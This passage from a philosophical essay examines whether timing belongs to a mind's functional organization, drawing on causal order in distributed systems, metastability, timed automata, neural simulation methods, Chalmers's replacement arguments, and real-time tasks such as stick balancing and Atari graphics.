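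Slowing a process makes its events later but doesn't change this order, provided that the processes still exchange the same messages. A race can change which messages they exchange. Lamport describes a scheduler that grants requests in the order they arrive. Process P₁ sends the scheduler a request and then sends a message to P₂, which responds by sending the scheduler another request. P₁ sends its request before P₂ does, but P₁'s request arrives second if it travels slowly enough. The scheduler then serves P₂ first, and later events may be quite different.

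The relation also covers only the messages the description includes. In another of Lamport's examples, someone makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend, who makes a request on another. The computers may put the friend's request first, because nothing in the system records the phone call. A description of a brain that listed only its synapses would similarly leave out signals such as nitric oxide.

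In 1974 the computer scientist Gilles Kahn described a kind of network in which races cannot affect the output. Yi, Mohaqeqi and Graf (2020), in *MIMOS*, give its rules:

- Each process computes fixed functions from the sequences it receives to the sequences it sends, and has no access to the state of any other process.
- Each channel has at most one sender and one receiver, keeps items in order, and can hold any number of them.
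- A process that reads from an empty channel waits until something arrives. It cannot check beforehand whether the channel is empty.

Given the same inputs, such a network always produces the same outputs, however fast or slow its parts are, as long as no process waits forever for its turn. Suppose a process repeatedly takes one number from channel X and one from channel Y and sends their sum. If X carries 1, 2, 3 and Y carries 10, 20, 30, the output is 11, 22, 33, however far Y lags behind X. A process that passes on whichever number arrives first breaks the third rule, because it has to respond to one channel while the other is empty. Its output might be 1, 2, 3, 10, 20, 30 or 10, 20, 30, 1, 2, 3, depending on which channel is faster.

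Yi and colleagues extend Kahn's networks with a channel that keeps only the latest value, which is useful for sensor readings. In their example, one process counts incoming items and sends a signal when the count reaches a threshold. The threshold starts at 5, and another process changes it to 6. If the change comes before the counter handles its fifth item, the signal comes one item later. The network's inputs still determine its outputs, but only together with their arrival times.

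Neurons resemble this extended network more than Kahn's original. A neuron's voltage leaks away between inputs, so a late input reaches the neuron in a different state than an early one would. Robots also break Kahn's rules. *Retriever* (2026), a paper on robot software, explains that real-time demands force robots to use limited buffers and drop data.

Kahn's result implies that if a mind is a Kahn network, a chip that computes the right function can replace any of its processes, however slow the chip is. In other networks, the same replacement might change how the network behaves. *A Generalized Kahn Principle for Abstract Asynchronous Networks* (2011) describes Brock and Ackerman's finding that a nondeterministic network can behave differently depending on which of two deterministic processes it contains, even when both compute the same function from input sequences to output sequences.

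Hardware engineers have a similar ideal, the *delay-insensitive* circuit, which works correctly whatever the delays in its gates and wires. Martin (1990), in *The Limitations to Delay-Insensitivity in Asynchronous Circuits*, assumes only that the delays are finite and positive. These circuits have no clock, and their parts wait for one another. One common part, the C-element, switches its output to 1 only when both inputs are 1 and back to 0 only when both are 0, so it does not matter which input changes first.

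Few useful circuits are completely delay-insensitive. Many clockless designs assume that when a wire branches to two gates, the signal reaches both at nearly the same time. *Analyzing Isochronic Forks with Potential Causality* (Manohar and Moses, 2015) uses an idea of causal order from distributed systems to prove exactly what this assumption requires. Roughly, the signal on the slower branch must reach its gate before any chain of events that began on the faster branch does. These circuits therefore still depend on a few races finishing in the right order.

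### Arbiters and metastability

An *arbiter* is a device that decides which of two signals came first. It has to turn a continuous quantity, the gap between the arrival times, into one of two outcomes. Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can always do this within a fixed time. He named the principle after the ass that starves between two bales of hay. Suppose the ass has a fixed time to reach a bale, and its position at the end of that time depends continuously on where it started. If some starting points take it to the left bale and others to the right, then some points in between leave it short of both.

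A perfectly reliable circuit could tell which of two game show contestants pressed a button first if it had unlimited time to decide. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Synchronization and metastability* (2009) includes this problem as an exercise.

In electronics, the undecided state is called *metastability*. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a ball balanced on top of a bump, which the slightest disturbance will send down one side or the other. In a simple model, the difference V between two voltages in the circuit grows from a small starting value V₀:

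V = V₀e^(t/τ)

Here τ is a time constant of the circuit. The circuit decides when the difference reaches a threshold V₁, which takes time τ ln(V₁/V₀). Starting ten times closer to perfect balance adds about 2.3τ to this time. An undecided circuit has probability e^(−t/τ) of remaining undecided after a further time t.

Engineers therefore give the circuit time to settle. In one of Ginosar's examples, τ is 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and the circuit has 1,000 picoseconds to settle. It becomes metastable two million times a second, but the average time between failures is 4 × 10²⁹ years. In another example, low voltage and high temperature raise τ to 100 picoseconds while the waiting time stays the same. The circuit fails every minute or two, even though its input changes far less often. This slowdown is partial because the circuit settles more slowly but the clock that sets its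 deadline runs at the same speed. If the clock and the inputs slowed by the same factor as the circuit, the chance of failure per input would not change.

A failure can also leave two parts of a system in states that correspond to different winners of the same race. Ginosar describes a spacecraft whose designers sent one input to two parallel synchronizers. One synchronizer settled on 1 and the other on 0, so too many units switched on at once and the power supply blew up.

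In Chalmers's combinatorial-state automaton, every component takes a definite next value at every step. A physical system that realizes such an automaton using arbiters has a small chance of missing a transition, so its transitions can be extremely reliable but never perfectly so.

### Timed automata

Some systems respond to how long an interval lasts as well as to what comes first. In the early 1990s, Rajeev Alur and David Dill described such systems by adding clocks to finite automata. In a *timed automaton*, all clocks advance at the same rate. A transition can reset a clock to zero and can have a condition such as "only if this clock reads less than 3". For example, a computer can recognize a double click by resetting a clock at the first click and checking whether it reads less than half a second at the next click.

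If every constant in a timed automaton and every time in its input are multiplied by the same positive number, the automaton goes through the same states. Alur and Dill used this fact to turn fractional constants into whole numbers. Scaling only the input times can change the result. For example, if two clicks within half a second count as a double click, slowing the clicks without changing that limit can turn a double click into two single clicks.

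Their theory also specifies exactly how precise the timing has to be. Suppose all the constants are whole numbers. Two sets of clock readings are equivalent if they agree on the whole-number part of each reading, on which readings are exactly whole, and on the order of the fractional parts. Readings above the largest constant need no further distinction. The automaton can make the same sequences of transitions from equivalent readings.

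Two clocks that read 1.2 and 2.7 are equivalent to two that read 1.4 and 2.5, because in both cases the second clock reaches 3 before the first reaches 2. If they read 1.7 and 2.2, the first clock reaches its next whole number sooner, and the automaton may behave differently. So the differences that matter are the results of races between clocks. Equivalent readings form a finite number of classes, so Chalmers's definition can include this kind of timing by adding a finite number of states.

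### Four levels of temporal requirement

These systems suggest a list of what an organization may need to keep when its speed changes, from the least demanding requirement to the most:

1. **Causal order.** The process that adds numbers from two channels needs only this. Each sum must come after the numbers that go into it, but any part of the system can be slowed by any finite amount.
2. **The order of racing events.** A game show buzzer lights a lamp for whoever presses first. If Ana presses 10 milliseconds before Ben, the result is the same as if she presses an hour before him. Delaying only her signal by 20 milliseconds gives Ben the lamp.
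3. **Ratios of intervals.** In Morse code, a dash lasts three times as long as a dot. Imagine a decoder that treats a tone as a dash if it lasts more than twice as long as the shortest tone in the message. For any message that contains a dot, it works at any steady sending speed. If someone stretches one dot to the length of a dash, the decoder reads a different letter, although the tones still come in the same order.
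4. **Absolute intervals.** An egg timer set for three minutes must ring after three minutes. If it runs ten times slower, the egg boils for half an hour.

A uniform slowdown preserves everything on this list except absolute intervals. A partial slowdown changes some ratios, and whether it changes the winner of a race depends on how close the race was. Even the egg timer's requirement is in a sense a ratio between the timer's speed and the speed at which the egg cooks, which doesn't slow down with the timer.

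Where a system belongs on the list depends partly on which events its description includes. Suppose a neuron fires when two signals arrive within 2 milliseconds of each other. We can describe this using the ratio of the gap between the signals to the 2-millisecond window. But if we count the closing of the window as an event, the order of events is enough, because the neuron fires when the second signal arrives before the window closes. The same approach works wherever a sharp threshold separates one result from another. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the change in a synapse's strength varies smoothly with the interval between two spikes, so the order of events can approximate the change as closely as one likes, but giving it exactly requires the interval.

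### Near-ties

People do not take exactly 400 milliseconds to respond every time. *Inseparability of Go and Stop in Inhibitory Control* attributes the wide spread of go times to noise, so the race model predicts only how likely a person is to fail to stop. Suppose the go process finishes after 400 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and the stop process finishes after 420, with a standard deviation of 20. If the times follow normal distributions and are independent, the chance that the action escapes is

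Φ((420 − 400)/√(50² + 20²)) ≈ 0.64

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than z. Doubling every duration doubles both the difference and the spread, so the chance is still 64 percent. Slowing only the go process by a tenth, including its variations, reduces the chance to 37 percent.

This probability can change even if each process keeps the same distribution of times. *Paradox resolved* (Colonius and Diederich, 2018) proposes a race with negative dependence, in which a fast go process tends to occur with a slow stop process. If the dependence is perfect, the standard deviation of the difference between their times is 50 + 20 = 70 milliseconds, and the chance of escape is 61 percent.

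Near-ties may also take longer to settle. Lamport mentions two models of human reaction time in which the time to decide grows without limit as the stimulus approaches the boundary between two answers. He complains that psychologists ignore this prediction when they draw curves through their data. Noise does not solve the problem of long delays, because a random vibration is as likely to keep a ball balanced as to knock it off.

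Suppose a silicon system has the same probabilities as a person, but in one near-tie the person presses the button and the silicon system does not. Chalmers's definition of isomorphs requires two systems to share a functional organization and to be in corresponding states. These two share an organization if it is described probabilistically, with each function fᵢ giving a probability for every possible next value. But they are no longer in corresponding states, so they are not isomorphs at that moment. The principle of organizational invariance therefore does not imply that their experiences match, and it would be odd if it did, since only one of them has just pressed a button.

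It would be too strict to say that a system shares the organization of a person's brain only if each race between subprocesses has the same outcome in both, because noise could change the outcome if the same brain ran the race again.

One could reply that the outcome was never a matter of chance. As Lamport notes, randomness in classical physics only reflects ignorance of the positions and velocities of atoms. A description that included every atom would determine the winner, so two systems that matched at that grain would always produce the same outcome. But Chalmers asks only for a grain that determines behavioral capacities and dispositions. The description can leave out the atoms if the relevant disposition is to press the button 64 percent of the time. It has to include them only if the disposition is to press the button given exactly this arrangement of atoms, and it is doubtful that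 any silicon system would match that description.

The dancing qualia argument requires the two circuits to be in corresponding states when someone flips the switch, not just to have equal probabilities, because otherwise the subject would notice something. A backup circuit with its own noise would stop matching the neurons after the first near-tie that ended differently in the two circuits. Chalmers could avoid this by giving both circuits the same noise or by copying the state from one to the other before each flip. The fading qualia argument needs neither, because Joe only has to say things that the original person might have said.

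## Timing in physical events and timing stored as data

If one of two racing neurons slows down, the other may win. In a computer simulation of the race, slowing the calculations for one neuron need not change the winner. The program stores *simulated time*, the time in the simulated process, as a number and uses it to determine which neuron finishes first. The calculations can take any amount of *physical time*, the time measured by a clock beside the computer.

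Suppose neurons A and B each send a signal to neuron C. A's signal takes 10 milliseconds to arrive and B's takes 11. Each signal adds 1 unit to C's voltage, which leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and C fires at 1.9 units. If the second signal arrives g milliseconds after the first, C's voltage reaches

1 + e^(−g/20)

so C fires if g is at most about 2.1 milliseconds. Programmers have two main ways of simulating such a network.

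### Clock-driven simulation

A *clock-driven* simulation moves every neuron forward together in fixed steps of simulated time, for example 0.1 milliseconds. At each step, the program

1. multiplies each neuron's voltage by e^(−0.1/20), or about 0.995, to account for the leak;
2. adds any signals due at this step;
3. resets each neuron that has reached its threshold, and enters its outgoing signals in a table under the steps at which they are due;
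4. adds 0.1 to the stored time.

If A and B both fire at time zero, the program stores A's signal under step 100 and B's under step 110. C's voltage is 1 at step 100 and decays to 0.951 by step 110. B's signal then raises it to 1.951, and C fires.

Suppose the computer usually takes 2 milliseconds of physical time per step. The ten steps between the two signals take 20 milliseconds. If the computer stops at step 105 for 40 seconds to install an update, the same ten steps take just over 40 seconds. C fires in both cases, because its voltage leaks once per step however long the step takes.

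The method rounds simulated time to the nearest step. If A's signal is due at 10 milliseconds and B's at 12.14, C should not fire, but the program moves B's signal to 12.1 milliseconds and C fires. Using a smaller step would prevent this error, but running the program on a faster computer would not.

### Event-driven simulation

An *event-driven* simulation jumps from one event to the next. It keeps a queue of future events, each with a *timestamp*, the simulated time at which the event is due. The program takes the event with the earliest timestamp, sets the stored time to that value, and updates only the neuron that the event affects. For each neuron it stores a voltage v and the time s of the last update. When a signal arrives at time t, the new voltage is

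v e^(−(t − s)/20) + 1

If the result is at least 1.9, the program resets the neuron and adds its outgoing signals to the queue. Timestamps don't have to be multiples of a step, so a gap of 2.14 milliseconds is not rounded, and C correctly does not fire. For a model this simple, the simulated intervals are exact except for the computer's rounding at around the sixteenth digit.

Suppose each event takes one microsecond of physical time to process.

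| Simulated time between two signals to C | Other events in between | Physical time between the two updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | None | 1 microsecond |
| 1 ms | 4,999 | 5 ms |
| 1 hour | None | 1 microsecond |

The ratio of physical to simulated intervals varies. In the second row the simulation runs five times slower than biology, and in the third it runs 3.6 billion times faster. But with a single queue, the whole network still moves through simulated time together, so this resembles a slowdown whose rate varies but is the same for every component at any moment.

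Parallel processors can even calculate simulated events out of order. Suppose one processor simulates neuron P, another simulates neuron Q, and signals between the neurons take at least 10 milliseconds of simulated time. Nothing that happens to P from 20 milliseconds onward can affect Q before 30, so once P's processor has reached 20 milliseconds, Q's processor can safely run ahead to 30. It may then calculate Q's firing at 28 milliseconds before P's processor has calculated P's firing at 22. The two firings are concurrent in Lamport's sense, since neither can affect the other. The computer's operations need to follow only causal order, the weakest kind of temporal requirement, although the neurons they simulate depend on exact intervals.

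A simulation needs a rule for handling signals that arrive at the same simulated instant. Suppose C's voltage is 0.95 when two such signals arrive, one adding 1 unit and the other subtracting 1 unit. A clock-driven program that adds up all the signals before it checks the threshold leaves C at 0.95. An event-driven program handles the signals one at a time, and if it takes the positive one first, C fires. The programmer therefore decides an outcome that physics would determine in a brain.

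### Numbers carried by delays

In *temporal computing*, a physical delay carries the data. *Computing with Clocks* (Edwards, Yakovlev and O'Keefe, 2024) describes machines that represent a number as the interval between a start signal and an end signal. The receiver measures the interval against a reference clock, so if the clock ticks every nanosecond, an interval of 70 nanoseconds means 70. Placing two intervals end to end adds their numbers, and stretching an interval multiplies its number. A machine can stretch an interval by changing a clock's frequency.

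The interval has to keep its length on the way to the receiver. Edwards and colleagues also require both ends to use the same time reference, or two references with a known ratio. Travel time doesn't matter if it is the same for both signals. If the start and end signals of a 70-nanosecond interval both arrive 500 nanoseconds late, the receiver still gets 70, but if only the end signal is 7 nanoseconds late, it gets 77. Slowing everything equally, including the clocks, also leaves the number at 70. If the sender runs at half speed and the receiver's clock does not, the receiver gets 140, so slowing only part of this kind of computer multiplies the number. A conventional computer can send the digits of 70 arbitrarily slowly without changing the number.

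The brainstem neurons that locate sounds and BrainScaleS chips resemble temporal computers because physical delays determine what they do. A timestamped simulation of the brainstem neurons could produce the same spikes at the corresponding simulated times. Whether it would have the same functional organization depends on whether relative timing must hold among physical events or stored time values only need to control the changes of state correctly.

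### The case for stored timing

Chalmers's definition of functional organization requires components, their possible states, and the right dependencies among them. A timestamp is a physical state of some memory cells, and it has effects. If the timestamp of B's signal had been 12.05 instead of 12.14, C would have fired. The simulation supports counterfactuals like this for every combination of signals, and Putnam's rock was disqualified because it does not. The definition does not require an interval stored as a number in memory to also occur as an interval between events in the machine.

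However, the definition suits clock-driven simulations better than event-driven ones. At the end of each step of a clock-driven simulation, all the stored voltages belong to the same simulated time, so the computer's state corresponds to the network's. In an event-driven simulation, a neuron that last received a signal at 3 milliseconds still has its old voltage in memory when the stored time is 11 milliseconds. One can work out the current voltage from v and s, but no memory cell contains it. When some processors run ahead of others, the computer may represent different parts of the network's state at 25 milliseconds at different physical moments. Chalmers counts two systems as isomorphs only if they are in corresponding states at the time in question, but there may be no moment when the computer's state corresponds to the network's state at 25 milliseconds.

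A defender of stored timing could use a coarser description that includes only the spikes and what each of them depends on, or could let the parts of one state occur at different physical times. Chalmers might not object to either. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he leaves open whether a Turing machine that writes a symbol and moves its head has made one transition or two, and thinks little depends on the answer. But someone has to choose one of these options before an event-driven simulation satisfies his definition.

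Satisfying the definition is also not enough unless minds depend on organization alone. In *The Causal Topography of Cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Similarly, the stored times of a simulated metronome's ticks may be exactly half a second apart, but a pianist in the room can't use it if the computer takes a minute over one tick and a microsecond over the next. Chalmers accepts that a computer could implement any computation that a stomach does without digesting anything. He thinks minds are different because implementing the right computation is what makes a system have a mind.

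### Van Gelder and Weiskopf on real time

The philosopher Tim van Gelder and other advocates of dynamical systems theory object that computational models of the mind leave out real time. Van Gelder remarks that names from the New York telephone directory could label the steps of a Turing machine as well as numbers do. Weiskopf (2004), in *The Place of Time in Cognition*, agrees that it makes no sense to ask how long a Turing machine spent in state 209, or what state it was in between times 54 and 55.

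Part of this complaint doesn't apply to a spiking simulation, since it can store the time 54.5 and use it to compute what happens next. But van Gelder regards a digital computer as a tool for calculating what a dynamical system does, and denies that the computer is one itself. On his view, the intervals belong to the model the computer is calculating, not to the computer's own organization.

According to Weiskopf, the claim that cognition unfolds in real time could mean that a brain is in a different cognitive state at practically every instant. He sees no reason to believe that, because a chemical can drift slightly further across a synapse without changing what the person is thinking. The claim could also mean that the duration of a mental process affects how well an organism copes with its surroundings. Weiskopf accepts this, but denies that duration must therefore be part of what makes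 the process what it is. Following the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, he argues that even if every possible thinker took the same time to divide 256 by 16, the duration would be a property of the implementation, meaning whatever did the dividing, and not of the calculation.

Van Gelder and other dynamicists also complain that psychologists can choose a symbolic model's extra timing assumptions to fit the data. Weiskopf replies that Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend did the same with their model of decision-making, fitting a parameter for the time each comparison takes. Van Gelder had used that model as an example of the dynamical approach.

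Division suits Weiskopf's argument because the answer is 16 however long the operation takes. Whether C fires, however, depends on the interval between two signals, so a model that left the interval out would give the wrong answer. His argument justifies leaving out the time an operation takes, but not the time an operation responds to. A model has to include that time, and can do so with a timestamp. Weiskopf also wants psychology to find generalizations that hold across physically different thinkers, which would be harder if the interval had to be physical. This gives psychologists a reason to accept stored timing, though someone could agree and still believe that experience depends on the physical intervals.

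### Breakdowns and rhythms

Miłkowski objects that abstract models also leave out much of a machine's causal structure. He imagines a Linux laptop that emulates an old Macintosh running WordPerfect. The emulator can crash, which can't happen on a real Macintosh because it has no emulator. Similarly, an event-driven simulation can fail when its queue fills the computer's memory, and no brain fails that way. Miłkowski does not think a more flexible formalism would help. He compares abstract models to a street plan of Warsaw that can't explain why he keeps walking north from his apartment, because it doesn't show the kiosks selling apples. He therefore wants an account of implementation to include the complete mechanism, with its parts and their dynamics.

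This shows that a simulation and a brain are different mechanisms. But a silicon neuron also fails differently from a living one. If having the same mind required failing in the same ways, no chip could replace a neuron, whatever its timing. Miłkowski is concerned with explanation in cognitive science and doesn't draw that conclusion.

Godfrey-Smith's emphasis on large-scale rhythms gives a more specific reason to doubt that stored timing is enough for experience. When a simulated brain has a rhythm of 25 cycles per second, the program stores values that rise and fall every 40 milliseconds of simulated time. Nothing in the computer has to rise and fall at that rate or at any fixed fraction of it, and the computer may update neurons one after another even if they fire together in the simulation. If experience depends on physically synchronized activity, such a simulation lacks something experience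 requires, whatever speed it runs at. A uniformly slowed brain would still have this activity, but at a slower rate.

A functionalist can reply that a rhythm matters only through its effects on neurons, and that the simulation includes these effects if its equations do. Campero and colleagues point out that neural oscillations are compatible with computational functionalism. The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Weiskopf quotes, suggests that oscillations might be high-level symbols that carry information around the brain. If so, a stored oscillation could serve the same function. The functionalist reply does not work against someone who thinks the physical pattern matters for its own sake, a view that Godfrey-Smith's conjecture allows.

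### How much physical time threatens functionalism

Campero and colleagues sort objections to consciousness in digital computers by strength and by whether they concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, what procedure it follows, or what physical structure it has. If the weakest objections are right, consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital computer might still be conscious. If stronger ones are right, consciousness in a digital computer is unlikely or impossible. They classify the claim that physical time matters as an objection of the weakest kind, about procedure, and Godfrey-Smith's view as an objection about physical structure that, if right, makes digital consciousness improbable.

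Physical time gets this mild treatment because a functionalist can make correct timing part of the computation, as Ritchie and Klein do for real-time computing. Campero and colleagues count this as an enriched form of functionalism, although the same computation could then no longer run in every medium. But if the enriched definition requires the right intervals between physical events, an event-driven simulation on an ordinary computer, which stores its timing as data, does not perform the computation, even if a digital computer with better-controlled timing would.

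Campero and colleagues also compare a computer running an algorithm with a description of the whole run laid out on a wall. Both preserve the order of the states, but they seem to be different computational processes. But the difference may have little to do with timing. Changing a state in the computer changes what follows, whereas painting over a state on the wall would leave the next one the same.

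Shiller's question about a computation paused for a thousand years also applies, on a smaller scale, to ordinary computers, which constantly pause one program to work on others. Campero and colleagues report that he also asks what happens when a computer alternates between two computations that each have experiences, and whether the experiences merge or a single subject has them by turns. An event-driven simulation could put the events of two simulated people in one queue, and the processor would switch between them whenever the next timestamp belonged to the other person. On Chalmers's definition these are two organizations, since nothing in one person depends on the state of the other. Someone who ties experience to physical intervals would have to accept that each person's experience could vary with how active the other's neurons were, because every extra spike in one person delays the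 other's next event.

### A gap in the replacement argument

Chalmers's fading qualia argument ends with a brain made entirely of silicon, but it doesn't cover a simulation whose timing is only stored as data. A chip with living neighbors has to match their physical timing, even if it uses timestamps internally. When the surgeon replaces the last neuron, the chips are still exchanging signals with the same physical timing as before. Chalmers also describes a case in which one person does the work of every neuron and keeps the records on paper. This case involves stored timing, but he doesn't discuss the change from physical to stored timing separately.

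A second series of replacements could fill the gap. An engineer takes two neighboring chips from the silicon brain and replaces them with one processor that simulates both. Signals between the two become entries in a queue. The processor holds signals to the rest of the brain until they are due and then sends them. The engineer adds a third chip to the simulation, then a fourth, until only the sense organs and muscles are outside it. The subject behaves the same way throughout. If experience faded during the replacements, the subject would at some point be as wrong about that experience as Joe was about his.

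The processor must meet deadlines as long as anything outside it runs in physical time. If the simulated region should respond to an outside signal after 2 milliseconds, the processor has 2 milliseconds to calculate the response. The series can therefore include irregular timing between deadlines, but not yet a pause of 40 seconds. To allow a pause that long, the engineer also has to replace the sense organs, the muscles and the surrounding world with simulations that use the same stored time. The engineer can then lengthen the pauses gradually.

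An opponent who shares Mogensen's view that experience is a pattern of synchronized brain activity has a better reply to this series than to the original one. In the original series, the activity stays synchronized as chips replace neurons, but it becomes vague whether it still counts as activity of a *brain*. In this series, the physical synchrony disappears one region at a time as a processor takes over from the chips. The opponent would still need neural holism if the engineer simulated the visual regions first.

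## A slowed mind coupled to a world at normal speed

A simulated person in a simulated world can run at any speed, because the person and the world slow down together. In the ordinary world, balls and cars move at their usual speed however slowly a person thinks. A person interacts with this world through *real-time coupling*, an exchange of inputs and outputs with events whose speed doesn't depend on the person's.

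Let x be the complete state of a person and w the state of the world around them. Each affects the other:

dx/dt = F(x, w)

dw/dt = G(w, x)

A uniform slowdown of the person divides F by k and does nothing to G. All the person's processes still keep time with one another, but the person and the world together have undergone a partial slowdown. On a clock that slows with the person, and so reads s = t/k, the equations become

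dx/ds = F(x, w)

dw/ds = kG(w, x)

The person is normal by this clock, and the world runs k times too fast. Someone slowed tenfold is in the same position as a normal person in a world running at ten times its usual speed. A sped-up upload would see the world slowed. The same mismatch arose in the stop-signal task, where the signal came at its usual time however slow the person was. How much of the world a slowed person can still handle depends on how quickly things go wrong.

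### Balancing a stick

A stick on a fingertip goes wrong quickly, and a short one falls faster than a long one. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, use a common model in which a person responds to the stick's tilt, φ, and to how fast the tilt is changing, but only after a delay of τ:

φ″(t) − aφ(t) = −pφ(t − τ) − dφ′(t − τ)

Here a = 3g/(2L), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the length of the stick, while p and d are the strengths of the two responses. If p is smaller than a, the response is too weak to overcome gravity. If p is much larger, the hand overshoots, because it is correcting a tilt that the stick no longer has. For a long stick, some range of strengths in between works. The range shrinks as the stick gets shorter, and it vanishes when aτ² = 2, which gives a shortest length of

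L = 3gτ²/4

The delay enters as a square because a stick four times as long takes only twice as long to fall.

| Slowdown of the person | Delay | Shortest stick |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 0.29 m |
| Twofold | 0.4 s | 1.2 m |
| Tenfold | 2 s | 29 m |
| Hundredfold | 20 s | 2.9 km |

Kovacs and colleagues tested the square law on 27 people, who balanced a simulated stick on a screen by moving a computer mouse. The equipment added about 0.12 seconds to each person's own delay, and the experimenters added as much as 0.3 seconds more. A length counted as balanced if the person kept the stick within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts. For most people the shortest length grew roughly with the square of the total delay. For everyone it was longer than the theoretical limit, as expected, because the formula assumes perfect control. The shortest length more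 than doubles when the model allows for a 10 percent error in how strongly a person responds to the tilt. The average total delay ranged only from about 0.4 to 0.7 seconds, so the figure of 29 meters is an extrapolation.

The formula also depends on what supports the stick. Insperger and Milton (2017), in *Stick balancing with feedback delay, sensory dead zone, acceleration and jerk limitation*, show that the formula holds for a stick on a fixed pin or on a hand much heavier than the stick. If the support weighs almost nothing, the limit is four times as long, 3gτ². They calculate that a moving arm behaves like a mass of 1.2 kilograms, and their sticks weigh at most 22 grams, so the shorter limit applies to people.

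With a delay of 0.23 seconds, the shortest stick a person could balance by reacting alone should be 39 centimeters, but skilled balancers kept a 30-centimeter stick up for four minutes. Insperger and Milton infer that the balancers' nervous systems probably use the delayed tilt, and the hand movements made since, to predict the present tilt. A simulation with perfect prediction and realistic limits on hand movement could balance a stick of only 6 centimeters.

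Prediction would not do much for a person slowed tenfold, because nobody can predict a small disturbance that hasn't reached their senses yet. In the time it takes to respond, a small tilt grows by a factor of

cosh(τ√a)

The tilt of a 30-centimeter stick grows by a factor of about 2 during a delay of 0.2 seconds, and by a factor of about 600,000 during a delay of 2 seconds. With the longer delay, a tilt of a hundred-thousandth of a degree would become 6 degrees before the slowed hand could respond.

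### Tasks with deadlines

A movement that would keep a stick balanced fails if it comes too late. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that much computing is like this. Their main example is *Pac-Man* for the Atari 2600 game console, in which the dots that Pac-Man eats were oblong blocks instead of round as in the arcade game.

The console had no memory set aside for video, so its program had to draw the dots as part of the background, along with the walls of the maze. Engineers had designed the graphics chip to draw symmetrical backgrounds, but a maze stops being symmetrical once Pac-Man has eaten some of the dots. The program therefore loaded the left half of each line, waited while the television's electron beam drew it, and swapped in the right half just before the beam reached it. The beam started a new line every 63.6 microseconds whether or not the program was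 ready, so on such a slow processor even the best programmers could draw only blocks.

The sequence of operations alone does not explain the blocks. Nor does it explain why the game worked, since another program could have computed the same pictures from the same inputs and delivered them too late. Ritchie and Klein conclude that correct timing was part of the task. Engineers distinguish three kinds of deadline for such tasks:

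- If a system misses a *hard* deadline, it has failed completely.
- A system may sometimes miss a *firm* deadline, but a late result is useless.
- After a *soft* deadline, a result gradually loses its value.

Keeping a short stick upright involves hard deadlines, hitting a tennis ball involves a firm deadline, and answering a friend's question involves a soft one. A tenfold slowdown would make the first two impossible and the third awkward.

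Weiskopf objects that timing belongs to the implementation and not to the computation. Ritchie and Klein think this is right only where the task is just to get the right answer. When a deadline helps define the task, an explanation of the machine's success must include how it meets the deadline. Weiskopf and Pylyshyn might ask why cost and beauty shouldn't count too, if time does. Cost and beauty don't affect whether an adding machine adds correctly, but lateness makes a picture of the maze wrong.

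Ritchie and Klein also deny that real-time computing just means fast computing. The Atari's processor was slow, and changing the picture too early would have spoiled it as surely as changing it too late. Nor is timing the same as computational complexity, which concerns how the number of steps grows with the size of a problem and not when any step happens. To the complaint that their example is unusual, they answer that such systems are everywhere, from aircraft controls to internet routers. (AI agents can face deadlines as well.)

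A subtler objection is that the deadline can be made part of the problem. Instead of computing A, the machine computes the pair (A, T), where T is the time at which it should deliver A, and this looks as timeless as any other mathematical problem. Ritchie and Klein reply, correctly, that specifying T doesn't explain how a machine predictably delivers A at T. But someone who only wants to know whether two systems have the same organization could still include the deadline in the specification, much as Alur and Dill added clocks to automata.

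If Ritchie and Klein are right, real-time computing depends on its medium, although many different machines can do it. They compare it to lifting an engine's valves, which parts of many designs can do as long as they fit the engine. Putnam's rock is not a problem for this view, because a rock can't perform a real-time task such as landing a plane, whatever automata it implements. Van Gelder's complaint that computational models ignore real time is also much weaker if the brain is a computer that has to meet deadlines.

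They describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time, but the Atari's deadlines came from the television. If the television and the player had slowed tenfold along with the console, the game would have gone on as before. Like the egg timer, the console had to keep pace with something outside it.

They don't discuss consciousness, and a missed deadline is weak evidence about it. A game console running at half speed executes the same program, even though the slowdown ruins the game. A chess player who runs out of time may have had the same thoughts, in the same order, as one who won with a slower clock.

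### Speed as a condition of intelligence

In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence. He argues that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He takes an example from *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's story about beings in a two-dimensional world. Wires in a flat brain could not pass over one another, but signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore be as richly connected as any other, but it would be slow. Dennett thinks it is no accident that our brains use all three dimensions.

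He then compares two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and built of beer cans and string. They compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. He says that for this reason alone we may call the fast one "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

Dennett does not believe that a mind comes into being at some critical speed. In a universe where the events that mattered unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow by the same factor and lose nothing. He adds that slowing down the outside world, if that made sense, would help the beer cans as much as speeding them up would.

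So the beer cans could become a mind without anyone rebuilding them. That is acceptable if "mind" means something that can control a body, which is roughly how Dennett uses the word here, leaving consciousness mostly to his other work. The same claim about pain is much harder to believe. Suppose two beer-can machines go through the same internal states, one because it is interacting with a suitably slow world and the other because someone is feeding it a recording of the first one's inputs. Only the first is controlling a body, but it would be odd if only the first could be in pain.

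Dennett also mentions a suggestion that some patients with Parkinson's disease have brains that are very slow but otherwise normal. He says the condition is no less crippling because only the pace has changed. One can agree and still think that such a patient has the same mind as before, in much more difficult circumstances. The same description fits a person slowed tenfold.

Dennett is criticizing Searle's Chinese room argument. He suspects that some of Searle's supporters are really persuaded by a different claim, that no electronic computer could control behavior as quick and clever as ours. This might be true if neurons use their molecules to compute, because a chip that simulated the molecules might not keep up. He thinks this is unlikely but not disproved. Cao later made a similar argument. Both Dennett and Cao allow that a fast enough machine could fill any role biology plays, which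 Searle denies.

### Changing the world or the body

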